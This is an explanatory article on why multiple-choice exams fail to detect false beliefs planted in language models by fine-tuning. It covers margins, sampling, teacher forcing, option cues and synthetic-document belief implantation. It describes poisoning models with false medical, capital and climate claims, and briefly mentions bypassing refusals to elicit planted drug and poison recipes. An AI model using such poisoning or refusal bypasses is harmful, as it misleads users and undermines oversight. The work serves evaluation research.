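A control can also reveal damage that doesn't show in a comparison with the original model. When Tian and Rizoiu put five solved examples before each question, the original model scored 72.07% and the one trained on the Beijing falsehood scored 72.08%. The control scored 73.24%, 1.16 points above the false-trained model (interval 0.66 to 1.65). This is good evidence that the original model is the wrong baseline, but weak evidence that the falsehood did general harm, because they ran the test after seeing the first results, and averaging over different orders of the answer options gave a small difference the other way.

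### What the average hides

Compared with the original model, accuracy fell in 49 of MMLU's 57 subjects after the false capital training and in 56 after the false spleen training. There were 1,423 questions that the original model answered correctly and both models in the spleen pair got wrong. The false-trained model's net loss was only about 1,124 questions, so it must have correctly answered at least about 299 that the original model got wrong, and these gains offset some of the losses.

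A drop in a subject score can be misleading evidence of a corrupted belief. Anatomy fell by 15.6 points after the false spleen training, but the control scored almost the same. The false-trained model answered 85 of the 135 anatomy questions correctly, and the control answered 84. College Medicine fell by 9.2 points after the false spleen training and by only 0.6 after the false capital training, but we would need to check the control before attributing the larger drop to the false spleen claim.

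Some subject scores are unstable even with a control. On Moral Scenarios, the difference between the two capital models ranged from −13.3 to +8.4 points depending on the order of the answer options. This was partly because the control had developed a bias toward the letter D, which it chose on 40.6% of all MMLU questions, compared with 24.2% for the original model. With 57 subjects, about three should pass a 95% significance threshold by chance.

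### Writing questions for the topics at risk

The obvious remedy is to ask about the facts that matter, which raises the first share in the dilution formula from under 1% to nearly 100%. If a model that used to get every item right on a purpose-built test now gets half of them wrong, its score falls by 50 points, which is noticeable without a paired comparison. Han and colleagues came close to this when they planted false statements linked to the exam questions themselves, and 36.0% of the answers changed.

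Such a test can be short. In the MedQA example, the ten relevant questions provide all the useful evidence, and the other 1,263 add only stray flips. Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions, in their case those whose answers are unlikely to flip. They asked a model each of 12,032 exam questions ten times with some randomness, and its score never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out saves time when testing compressed models, but it would be a mistake when looking for corrupted beliefs. A sound model gets the maximum dose of paracetamol right every time, so that question would be dropped. A flip on such a question is also more suspicious than a flip on one the model was always unsure about.

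A tester who doesn't know which topics were corrupted could divide a broad exam into 100 topics and look for a cluster of losses in each. But testing 100 topics creates 100 chances of a false alarm, so the significance threshold for each topic has to drop from 5% to 0.05%. Meeting that threshold takes eleven losses and no gains, compared with five for a tester who knew where to look. The exam has only ten questions on the corrupted facts, so even losing all ten wouldn't be enough.

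Writing more questions helps only up to a point. Testing five important facts about each of 1,000 drugs, with ten questions per fact, would take 50,000 questions, about forty times as many as MedQA has. A language model could draft them, but someone would still have to check the answers. Real practice is broader still. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) compares MedQA with real clinical notes and finds that real cases involve many more medical concepts than the exam's streamlined ones. Some of the extra concepts are just clutter in hospital notes, but a model could be wrong about any of them.

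Testers can start with facts that would hurt someone if wrong, such as maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations, or with subjects where misinformation is common, such as vaccines. This is sensible when they can't test everything, but it covers only the topics they choose. Even a test on the right topic may miss the corrupted detail. For example, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false posts about Australian bushfires, and some of the models dropped the false number of arrests but kept the false story about arson.

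## Why a model can rank the true answer first and write the false one

Suppose the exam does ask for the maximum dose of paracetamol, and the model picks 4 grams. Option ranking records only that 4 grams came first. The model gets the same point whether it assigns 4 grams a probability a million times higher than 6 grams or only slightly higher, although in the second case it is much closer to giving dangerous advice.

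### The margin

The missing information is the margin, which is the log-probability of the false answer minus that of the true one. A negative margin means that the true answer is ahead. Tian and Rizoiu convert the margin into a preference between 0 and 1:

preference for the false answer = exp(F) / (exp(T) + exp(F))

Here F and T are the mean log-probabilities per token of the false and true answers. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) applies the same formula and length correction to models that read images. The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), so a margin of zero gives a preference of 0.5.

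Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with half a billion parameters on 500 false statements about each of several countries' capitals. The model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases, but in those 15 the average margin between the false and true capitals moved from −18.4 to −0.15. In a choice between the two, a margin of −18.4 gives the false capital a probability of about one in a hundred million, while −0.15 gives it 1 / (1 + exp(0.15)), or 0.46. A test that checks only which capital ranks first marks the model correct both before and after training.

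In the other 18 cases, the average margin moved from −16.4 to +0.30, which corresponds to a preference of 0.57. The two groups shifted by similar amounts and ended close together, but one passed the test and the other failed.

These preferences are for a fact with the average margin, but margins vary a lot between facts. If nine facts have a margin of −20 and a tenth has a margin of 0, the average margin is −18, but the average preference is 0.05, almost all of it from the tenth fact. Something like this probably happened here, because in related runs with models of the same size, even those trained on the true capitals had an average preference of 0.05 to 0.09 for the false ones. A tester should therefore look at each fact's margin.

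A small margin between a model's first and second choices doesn't prove corruption. Bondielli and colleagues measured the difference in perplexity between the top two statements for each of 95 models, and it was close to zero for nearly all of them. This is partly because perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token. Suppose two 20-token statements differ only in a number, and the model assigns the true number 20 times the probability of the false one, a log-probability difference of about 3. Averaged over 20 tokens, the difference is only 0.15. A small margin is suspicious mainly when a clean copy of the same model has a large one.

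Margins can also show that a repair is incomplete. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu retrained corrupted models on the true capitals and gave clean models the same retraining. Both groups then ranked the true capital first in 98.8% of comparisons. But the median margins were between −4.5 and −5.1 in the previously corrupted models, and between −12.9 and −16.8 in the clean ones. The odds of the false capital against the true one were therefore about 1 to 100 in the previously corrupted models and less than 1 to 400,000 in the clean ones.

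*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of tests that compare two candidate answers, which register a change only when it is large enough to put the wrong candidate ahead. Liu and colleagues would instead compare the probabilities of every possible next token before and after the model was changed. This catches smaller shifts, but it requires a copy of the earlier model and can't distinguish a new falsehood from a harmless change of wording.

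### Preferring an answer is different from writing it

A preference of 0.46 does not mean the model writes the false capital 46% of the time, since most of the probability may go to other continuations.

In a separate run, Tian and Rizoiu spread 999 false statements across several countries. The average probability of the false answer's first token rose from 0.7% to 12.8% in one model and from almost zero to 13.5% in a larger one. Neither model wrote a false capital for any of 55 prompts. If the software had sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about seven of the 55 replies should have started with that token, so it presumably always chose the most probable one. That kind of test can't reveal a false answer that ranks second, however close its probability is to that of the top answer.

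The gap between ranking and writing can be very large. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied facts that change, such as who runs a company, in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They selected cases where a model preferred the former office holder but could recover the newer one when the question mentioned a date. With the year placed before the question, four models ranked the newer name above the older one in 61% to 81% of test cases, but wrote it in only 1% to 15%. Often they named nobody, as in one reply that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so the gap would probably be smaller in a chatbot.

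### Sampling the second choice

Chatbots commonly sample their replies, so a claim in second place sometimes gets written. If each reply has probability p of containing the false claim, the chance of seeing it at least once in k replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss the claim, but if a hundred users each ask once, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will see it.

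*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) showed this with models that had been trained to forget certain material. When the software always chose the most probable token, many of the models seemed to have forgotten it. One model, asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, produced an unrelated sentence about debris. But when the same model was sampled 64 times, at least one reply gave the number, 669.

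They drew those samples at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favors probable tokens. This setting raises each probability to the fifth power and then rescales, so a token that was one third as probable as the top token becomes 1/243 as probable. The number still appeared in the samples. The material in this experiment was true, but a false claim could surface in the same way.

More sampling doesn't always reveal what a model has learned. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model could internally rank the correct answer above every wrong candidate but didn't write it once in 1,000 attempts. If false claims can be just as hard to elicit, a tester could read 1,000 replies without finding one.

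### The first words constrain the rest

A model may be nearly as likely to write a false claim several words long as to write its first word. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, the model became much more confident about the rest of a forgotten phrase once it had sampled the first token, so the main obstacle was sampling that token.

The first words a model writes can also change its answer to a different question. Tian and Rizoiu asked a model that had learned false capitals which currency the capital of France uses. When they requested only the currency, the model wrote "Euro". When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then, continuing from its own false statement, "Pound Sterling".

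Across 231 such questions, models trained on false capitals gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and only once when they didn't. Models trained on the true capitals never did. Only four of the questions met all of Tian and Rizoiu's conditions for a fair comparison, including that the model knew the false city's currency, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. It also suggests that short exam answers can look better than explanations because a model can recall that France uses the euro without bringing up its capital.

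An early mistake can have the same effect in an uncorrupted model. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not a prime number, then supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. Models in that study often identified such claims as wrong when asked about them separately. Tests of generator–validator consistency try to measure this kind of mismatch. Today's models are far better at arithmetic than GPT-4, but they still generate each word based on the ones before it.

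### Longer answers contain more claims

If an answer makes n independent claims, each with probability e of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − e)^n. For ten claims at 5% each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A model that is right 95% of the time on single questions could therefore make a mistake in two of every five ten-claim answers.

Claims in a real answer are not independent, though. In the extreme case, all ten depend on the same premise, so they are either all true or all false. Only 5% of answers would then contain an error, but every claim in those answers would be false.

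Errors in ordinary text seem to be much less closely linked. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked biographies written by GPT-4o and found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in consecutive claims. If each claim depends only on the one before it, this correlation lowers the 40% figure to 37%.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that errors do build on one another, and more so in larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, meaning a fact-check failed to confirm them. After an unsupported claim, the rate was about 50%, or 1.71 times as high. These rates correspond to a correlation of about 0.2, so the two studies' numbers differ less than their conclusions suggest.

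Both also tried to test whether early errors cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues put a mistake in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford. The second sentence's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was no worse. But little in an actor's biography depends on the exact birth date, whereas a whole dosing schedule may depend on the maximum dose. Chakrabarti instead made models less likely to choose tokens on which they disagreed unusually sharply with a larger model. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is evidence that errors spread, although the larger model may also have helped by knowing more.

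The error rate can also rise with the length of the text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. They attribute most of the decline to GPT-4o running out of facts it knew well. At an error rate of 9.5%, ten independent claims would include at least one error 63% of the time.

A corrupted belief differs from these scattered errors because it concerns the same fact each time. Response length matters mainly because it gives the fact more chances to come up. A two-sentence reply about back pain may not mention a dose, but a full page of advice probably will.

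### Writing the false answer with the true one ranked first

Tian and Rizoiu compared ranking and writing on the same questions. They trained a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model on false capitals for 12 countries. Llama asserted a false capital 17 times, and in 10 of those cases it had ranked the true capital higher. The same thing happened five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. None of the models wrote the true capital after ranking the false one higher.

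Random sampling can't explain these cases, because Tian and Rizoiu always took the most probable token. One possible explanation is that the ranking measured the probability of a bare city name, while the model often wrote a full sentence. When they asked Llama for just the city, only one of its 12 replies was a false city name alone, but five more were full sentences asserting a false capital. The false training text used sentences like "The capital of France is Berlin", so starting such a sentence may have made the false ending more probable.

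Averaging over tokens can also put the true answer first when the model is about to write the false one. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Argentina is Berlin:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Mean probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Berlin | 0.40 | none | 0.40 |

The mean here is the geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging log-probabilities. "Buenos Aires" ranks first because "Aires" is almost certain after "Buenos". But the software chooses one token at a time, and "Berlin" has the more probable first token, so the model writes "Berlin".

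The ranking also depends on the prompt. The Llama model that ranked the truth first in those ten cases ranked the false capital first in all 12 cases when it had to complete a plain statement. The same model could therefore pass or fail an exam depending on the wording of its questions.

Each of the three models had only one training run, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Models can also write the true answer after ranking it second. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote the newer name in 21% of the cases where it had ranked the outdated one higher.

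### Steady likelihoods, false climate answers

Keeping the margin might seem to solve the problem, but a study of climate misinformation shows that it can fail too. Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on false answers to questions about climate change. They then compared the probability of a true answer with those of five false ones:

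Truth Ratio = max(0, 1 − mean probability of the false answers / probability of the true answer)

All probabilities are per token. A score of 0.277 on a question would mean that the false answers were, on average, 72% as probable as the true one. The score reflects both whether the true answer is more probable and by how much.

| On questions with true reference answers | Before | After false training |
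|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.277 | 0.256 |
| Per-token probability of the true answer | 0.038 | 0.186 |
| Written answers that agreed with the reference | 59.7% | 31.4% |
| Written answers that contradicted it | 6.4% | 41.6% |

GPT-4-Turbo graded the written answers. In one, the retrained model wrote that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimeters since 1993. Fore and colleagues cite NASA data showing a rise of almost 4 inches, or about 100 millimeters.

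The true answers became almost five times more probable per token even as the model wrote many more false ones. Fore and colleagues attribute the increase to style. The model's answers averaged 159 tokens before the training and 20 afterwards, close to the length of the reference answers. The model had learned to write short, direct answers, so short, direct true answers became more probable too.

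Short answers don't seem to explain the rise in contradictions. When Fore and colleagues trained the corrupted model further on true claims, its answers were still only about 22 tokens long, but the share that contradicted the reference fell to 17.6%. They didn't train a matched control on true claims alone, so we can't tell exactly how much of the increase came from the false content.

One reason the Truth Ratio barely moved may be that GPT-4-Turbo produced the false answers by altering true ones, so they didn't necessarily match what the model had learned. Training a model to say that the seas have hardly risen won't necessarily make it favor a statement that they have fallen. Tian and Rizoiu could measure the right margin because they knew which false capital they had planted. An exam writer usually has to guess which false answer a model has learned, and if the exam omits that answer,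 a corrupted model may rank the truth above every other option.

### Supplying the correct words

Any method that scores the full text of an answer can also miss a false belief, because the evaluator supplies the correct earlier words. To score "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the software gives the model "Wilhelm" and checks the probability of "Conrad", even if the model would have started with "Albert". This is called teacher forcing, after a technique used in training. A model that would have named the wrong person can still give "Conrad" and "Röntgen" high probabilities.

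Teacher forcing has contributed to very optimistic results in research on editing facts in a model's weights. Editing methods typically succeed about 96% of the time in tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers in a Llama 2 model, then let the model answer the questions unaided. On average, it gave the corrected answer only 38.5% of the time.

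Yang, Sun and colleagues' test differed from the usual ones in several ways, so they changed one feature at a time on a Llama 3 model. When the prompt included an instruction, letting the model write its own answer instead of using teacher forcing lowered the scores of five editing methods by 8 to 38 percentage points. Without an instruction, the drop was at most 14 points.

Cutting off the output had an even larger effect in the tests without an instruction. The usual tests stop the model once it has written as many tokens as the correct answer contains. The five methods scored between 70% and 100% with this cutoff, but between 5% and 48% when the model ended its own output. Without the cutoff, the model often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One reply began correctly with "April 1st" and went on to say that this day "ends at noon on April 2nd". A test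 with the same cutoff would count "4 grams" as correct even if the model would have continued with "or 6 if the pain is severe".

Teacher forcing can also make a model appear to know facts that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions. With teacher forcing, it predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly for the questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% for those it had got wrong, so the score hardly distinguished facts the model knew from facts it didn't. Some words are easy to predict whatever the question, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts".

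When a test scores the text of each option, a long true answer can score well on words that follow almost automatically once the evaluator has supplied the first one. Scoring by letter avoids this problem because the model has to produce only one token, but the listed options can then provide clues.

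## What the listed options give away

Unlike a user's question about the right dose of paracetamol, an exam question lists the answer, 4 grams, among its options. A model that would never have written that figure unaided may still recognise it. The list also lets a model rule out implausible answers and get full credit for picking the most plausible one left. Sometimes a pattern in the options gives away the answer even without the question. These cues help sound models as well as corrupted ones.

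### Seeing the right answer

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models can represent the past, measured how much it helps models to see the right answer next to a wrong one. It took models' low-scoring written answers and offered them as wrong options alongside the right answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, picked the right one 71% to 84% of the time, although they had just got the same questions wrong. Nobody had corrupted these models, but a model that writes 6 grams could reject its own answer in the same way when it sees 4 grams beside it.

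A model can also use the list to notice when its first answer is wrong. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noticed that models write longer replies to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. The models typically first try to solve the problem without using the options. If their answer isn't listed, they try again or check the options one by one.

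Suppose a model has learned that the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is 5 grams, and a test offers 2, 4, 6 and 8 as options. The model can rule out 5 because it isn't listed, choose 4 and be marked correct. The test can't record an error that its author didn't list. When a user with back pain asks for the maximum dose, there are no options to signal that 5 is wrong, so the model may give that answer.

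Scores also depend on when a model sees the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, varied this timing across 27 models and 15 sets of questions. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-text accuracy when models reasoned before seeing the options, but large models did much better than in free text when they could reason with the options in view. With the options available, a model can work backwards, for example by trying each listed number in an equation until one fits.

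Raman and colleagues graded free-text answers with a program, which limited the answers to numbers, formulas and short phrases, so the result may not fully apply to medical advice. But a tester can easily follow the same order by asking for a drug's maximum dose, waiting for the model's answer, and only then showing it the answer options.

### Ruling out the others

A model that can't recognise the right answer may still recognise some wrong ones. If it rules out m of k options and guesses among the rest, its chance of being right is 1/(k − m). With five options, blind guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and ruling out three raises this to 50%.

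A study of news chatbots suggests that this sort of partial knowledge can raise scores a lot. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote five-option questions from same-day BBC reports on events that happened after the chatbots' training had ended. With web search switched off, the systems still got 51% to 61% right. Some of these answers surely came from ordinary knowledge, since one question asked when a Turkish district had split from its neighbour, which was not a recent event. But Suzgun and colleagues had designed the wrong options to resist elimination, and scores so far above the 20% expected by chance suggest that they only partly succeeded.

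Option ranking also rewards a model that would accept several options, as long as it ranks the right one highest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed this with models that are now old in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly however the options were ordered, then asked it about each option separately. On general exam questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but also 58% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options and 27% of the wrong ones. Part of this comes from a general tendency to answer yes, but a model with that tendency could pick 4 grams from a list and still answer yes when asked whether the limit is 6.

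Wang and colleagues then replaced the right answer with "None of the above". On questions the models had always got right, GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o and five newer models, on 68 MedQA questions that a clinician had checked to make sure no correct option remained. Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 points, and fell least in the two reasoning models.

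Bedi and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching in place of reasoning. It could also be reluctance to choose an unusual option, and some models have the opposite bias. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made similar changes to exam questions, and one small medical model, MediPhi, scored 3.8 points higher on the altered Polish exams. It favoured "None of the answers is correct" whatever the question. The test therefore measures a model's bias for or against that option as well as its medical ability.

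### Answering without the question

Options can give away the answer even to a reader who never sees the question. For example, if an exam writer surrounds the right dose with lower and higher ones, the right dose ends up in the middle of the list. To find out how common such patterns are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen.

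| Exam | Chance (%) | Accuracy without the question (%) | Share solved, if the rest are guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (images also withheld) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses as before. For MMLU, 0.19 + 0.81/4 gives 39%.

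Attempts to make multiple-choice tests harder seem to have made some of them easier to solve from the options alone. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers. More options should make guessing less successful, but Chandak and colleagues' classifier could solve a larger share of items without the question than it could on MMLU, probably because machine-written wrong answers resemble one another. The classifier also did better on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of an older test selected partly to remove this problem, than on the original.

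These figures come from models specially trained to find patterns in the options, and an ordinary test-taker would use fewer of them. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after this training, and 23% without it. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on medical questions, using three models without such training. With the question completely hidden, the models averaged 6.7 points above chance, and the best of them, GPT-4o, scored 37%. When they had to answer in free text, still without seeing the question, they were almost never right.

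Items that a model can solve from the options alone don't help a tester find corrupted beliefs. If the model picks the right answer from the dose's place in the list, that answer won't change when the model's belief about the dose does. An exam could therefore understate the damage even if it has many questions on the corrupted topic.

### How far sound models fall

Several teams have asked ordinary models the same questions with and without answer options, and scores nearly always fall when the options are removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that fourteen current models lost 31 points on medical exams. Singh and colleagues found an average loss of 39 points in GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. People who took the same test lost 22 points, so open questions are harder for everyone, but the models depended on the options more.

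Suzgun and colleagues found a smaller loss in newer systems. They put one day's questions to six chatbots in both formats, with web search on, and compared 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three model judges did the grading. The loss ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The 850 pairs come from only 150 different questions, so they are weaker evidence than 850 independent pairs would be, but a gap of 16 points is too large to be due to sampling chance.

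Lucky guesses explain part of these losses. Raman and colleagues give a formula for the rest:

excess = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

A model's multiple-choice score can be compared with that of an imaginary model that knows only the answers it can write and guesses the rest. In the news study, a chatbot that could write 70% to 71% of the answers would score 76% to 77% on five-option questions this way. The actual score was about 10 points higher. Guessing therefore accounts for about 6 of the 16 points between the written and multiple-choice scores, and the rest presumably come from recognition and elimination. Guessing can't be the main cause in Singh and colleagues' results either, because with four options it adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that can write no correct answers.

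Some of the fall in accuracy when options are removed has nothing to do with what a model knows. Many exam questions make little sense without their options, which show what kind of answer is wanted and how precise it should be. A model might reply "a blood vessel in the neck" when the correct answer is a particular artery. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of their questions because they were too vague or had several right answers. Vague questions can't explain the whole fall, though, because accuracy still dropped by more than 20 points on the remaining questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam. The best model scored about 60% on those questions without the options.

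Other published gaps are harder to interpret. Lasik and colleagues report that their best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on English exams and 31 on Polish ones. But these figures come from altered questions that still had options or numbered statements. Some required the model to name every correct statement and no others, so the marking was stricter and the format was different. On questions with no options, the same model got 63% right.

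*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 clinical benchmarks and may be the source of the most often quoted gap between knowledge and practice scores in medicine. It classes 21 of the benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixed. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the American licensing exam, but 46%, 60% and 70% on three practice tests (DiagnosisArena, HealthBench and MedAgentBench, respectively).

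Gong and colleagues may well be right that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness, but the score gaps in their review don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if someone simply deleted the options. The practice tests differ from the exams in difficulty as well as format, and the scores come from separate studies that the review did not pool. HealthBench grades whole conversations against physicians' criteria, so 60% there doesn't mean the same thing as 60% of exam questions. The review also cites a closer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with a patient, but in those conversations the model had to draw out information that a written case would have supplied.

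### Multiple choice as a ranking tool

Someone choosing between two models may not care that both scores are inflated, as long as the better model scores higher. In the news study, the six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever judge graded the free text. This is a serious point in favour of multiple choice, but the study compared only six systems, one of them far weaker than the others, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions.

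Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models and found that removing the options changed their order considerably. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 dropped several places, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose. The choice of models is one likely reason these results disagree with those of Suzgun and colleagues, who tested commercial chatbots, all trained by their developers for conversation. Chandak and colleagues included open models whose developers may have paid more attention to exam scores. Listing the options can also make models look more alike than they are. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which asks how a tutor should respond to a difficult student, eleven models scored between 49% and 63% with options, and their scores varied more when they had to write the response.

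Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for tasks that involve comparing answers and repair its faults with methods from education. One is to deduct marks for wrong answers and let the model abstain. With four options and a third of a mark off for each mistake, a blind guess earns an average of 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3, which is zero. A model that has ruled out two wrong options still earns a third of a mark on average by guessing, so the penalty doesn't remove the advantage of elimination. Chandak and colleagues want to replace multiple choice in most tests, but they also see a use for reporting it alongside free text, because it is graded by matching letters and the model's wording can't affect the grade.

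Options don't always help. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) put the same questions about long recordings to five commercial models in both formats. A model was clearly right only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. Lettered lists can also lower scores. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of 22 models on HellaSwag, a test where the model chooses the natural ending to a short description. The average was 34% with lettered options and 71% when the software scored the text of each ending.

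A badly chosen prompt can even make a model look worse on multiple choice than on open questions. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier prompt for the Polish exams, which contained a sample answer, biased many models towards that answer. With that prompt, the medical model Meditron3-70B scored 16.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing. With a plainer prompt and output restricted to valid answers, it scored 55.8%. It got 46.5% of the open questions right, so with the old prompt it would have seemed far better at open questions than at multiple choice. The comparison is rough because the open questions were a selected subset of the exams.

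### When a drop suggests corruption

A lower score in free text is therefore normal, and a fall of 15, 30 or even 40 points is no evidence of a corrupted belief. Comparing the fall with some other company's model doesn't help much, since the losses in the news study differed by a factor of two between sound chatbots. The useful comparison is with a matched control, which faces the same vague questions and the same grader:

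extra drop = (options − open) for the false-trained model − (options − open) for the control

The extra drop should also be concentrated on particular topics. Here is an invented example for a model trained on false claims about vaccines, with 1,273 questions in all and 100 on vaccines:

| | With options (%) | Open (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, all questions | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| False-trained, all questions | 79 | 48 | 31 |
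| Control, vaccine questions | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| False-trained, vaccine questions | 76 | 20 | 56 |

Over the whole exam, the extra drop is 1 point, with a standard error of about 2.5 if we treat the four scores as independent, so it is indistinguishable from zero. On the vaccine questions, the extra drop is 26 points, with a standard error of about 9, and a tester should take it seriously. An extra drop of similar size on every topic would more likely mean that the training had made the model worse at writing answers in general.

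The extra drop detects only damage that the options hide. If the false-trained model had scored 50% on the vaccine questions with options and 20% without, its drop would be 30 points, the same as the control's, even though the model had lost 30 points in both formats. A tester who looked only at the gap between formats would miss this loss.

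## Planted false facts, from exam question to open answer to decision

Researchers who plant a false fact know which question to ask about it, so they can test a model on the same fact with an exam question, an open question and a larger task. The medical experiments mostly didn't do this. A direct question, even a multiple-choice one, often exposes a planted fact more reliably than a task that depends on it. But some planted facts change what a model does even when it answers the direct question correctly.

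### Four ways to ask about a planted fact

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) introduced four measures that later experiments reused. The team, mostly from Anthropic, worked mainly with one of the company's older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To plant a fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then generated a list of document types that might mention the fact, wrote about 40,000 such documents and revised them for consistency. Finally, the team trained Haiku on the documents as if they were ordinary web text.

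They planted twelve facts this way. Some were false versions of recent news, such as a claim that twelve nations were bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. Others contradicted basic knowledge, including an inverse cube law of gravity and advice to bake cakes at 450°F. The baking examples below are invented to show how the measures differ.

| Measure | What the model gets | Answer that counts as belief |
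|---|---|---|
| Recall item | Four temperatures, including 450°F but not necessarily 350°F | 450°F |
| True-or-planted item | A multiple-choice question that lists both 350°F and 450°F | 450°F |
| Open question | "How should I bake a vanilla cake?" | Advice that a model judge finds closer to the planted claim |
| Reasoned comparison | Full descriptions of both versions, with a request to reason about which is more likely true | The planted version |

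Training moved the model towards the planted facts on the recall items, the true-or-planted items and the open questions, in every group of facts. Scores were lower on the reasoned comparison, where models saw both descriptions and recovered the truth more often, especially for the least plausible claims.

The recall item is the weakest evidence of belief. Anyone who has read about a hoax can answer questions about it without believing it, and even untrained models beat the 25% expected by chance because a question's wording can hint at the planted answer. The true-or-planted item is closest to an ordinary exam question, if the exam writer happens to include the planted falsehood among the wrong options. It detected the planted facts well, which is evidence that multiple choice can detect a corrupted belief when a question covers the corrupted fact.

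A broad exam usually doesn't include a question about the planted fact. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues planted false instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine in a model. When they bypassed the model's refusals, it almost always gave the false instructions, yet its score on the college chemistry section of MMLU did not fall. That section is unlikely to include a question about either recipe, so this is a gap in coverage.

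Another of their tests does suggest that the question format matters. They put a correct description of the topic in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Haiku then switched to the true answer on the true-or-planted items, but its open answers and reasoned comparisons changed much less. A tester who supplied the correct facts with the exam, much as PubMedQA supplies an abstract, would have thought the model sound, even though a user who supplied the same facts could still have received the false advice.

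### A model told to pretend

A high score on these measures doesn't prove that a model holds a false belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with the claim that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. Its author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents, three times over, and asked 50 questions per measure. For comparison, the author also told the original model to pretend that the claim was true.

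| Measure | Trained on the honey claim (%) | Told to pretend (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall item | 60 | 100 |
| True-or-planted item | 48 | 100 |
| Open question | 78 | 100 |
| Reasoned comparison | 52 | 100 |

The post doesn't label the trained model's four scores, so the table lists them on the assumption that they follow the order in which the post introduces the measures. The untrained model, when not told to pretend, scored close to zero on nearly everything.

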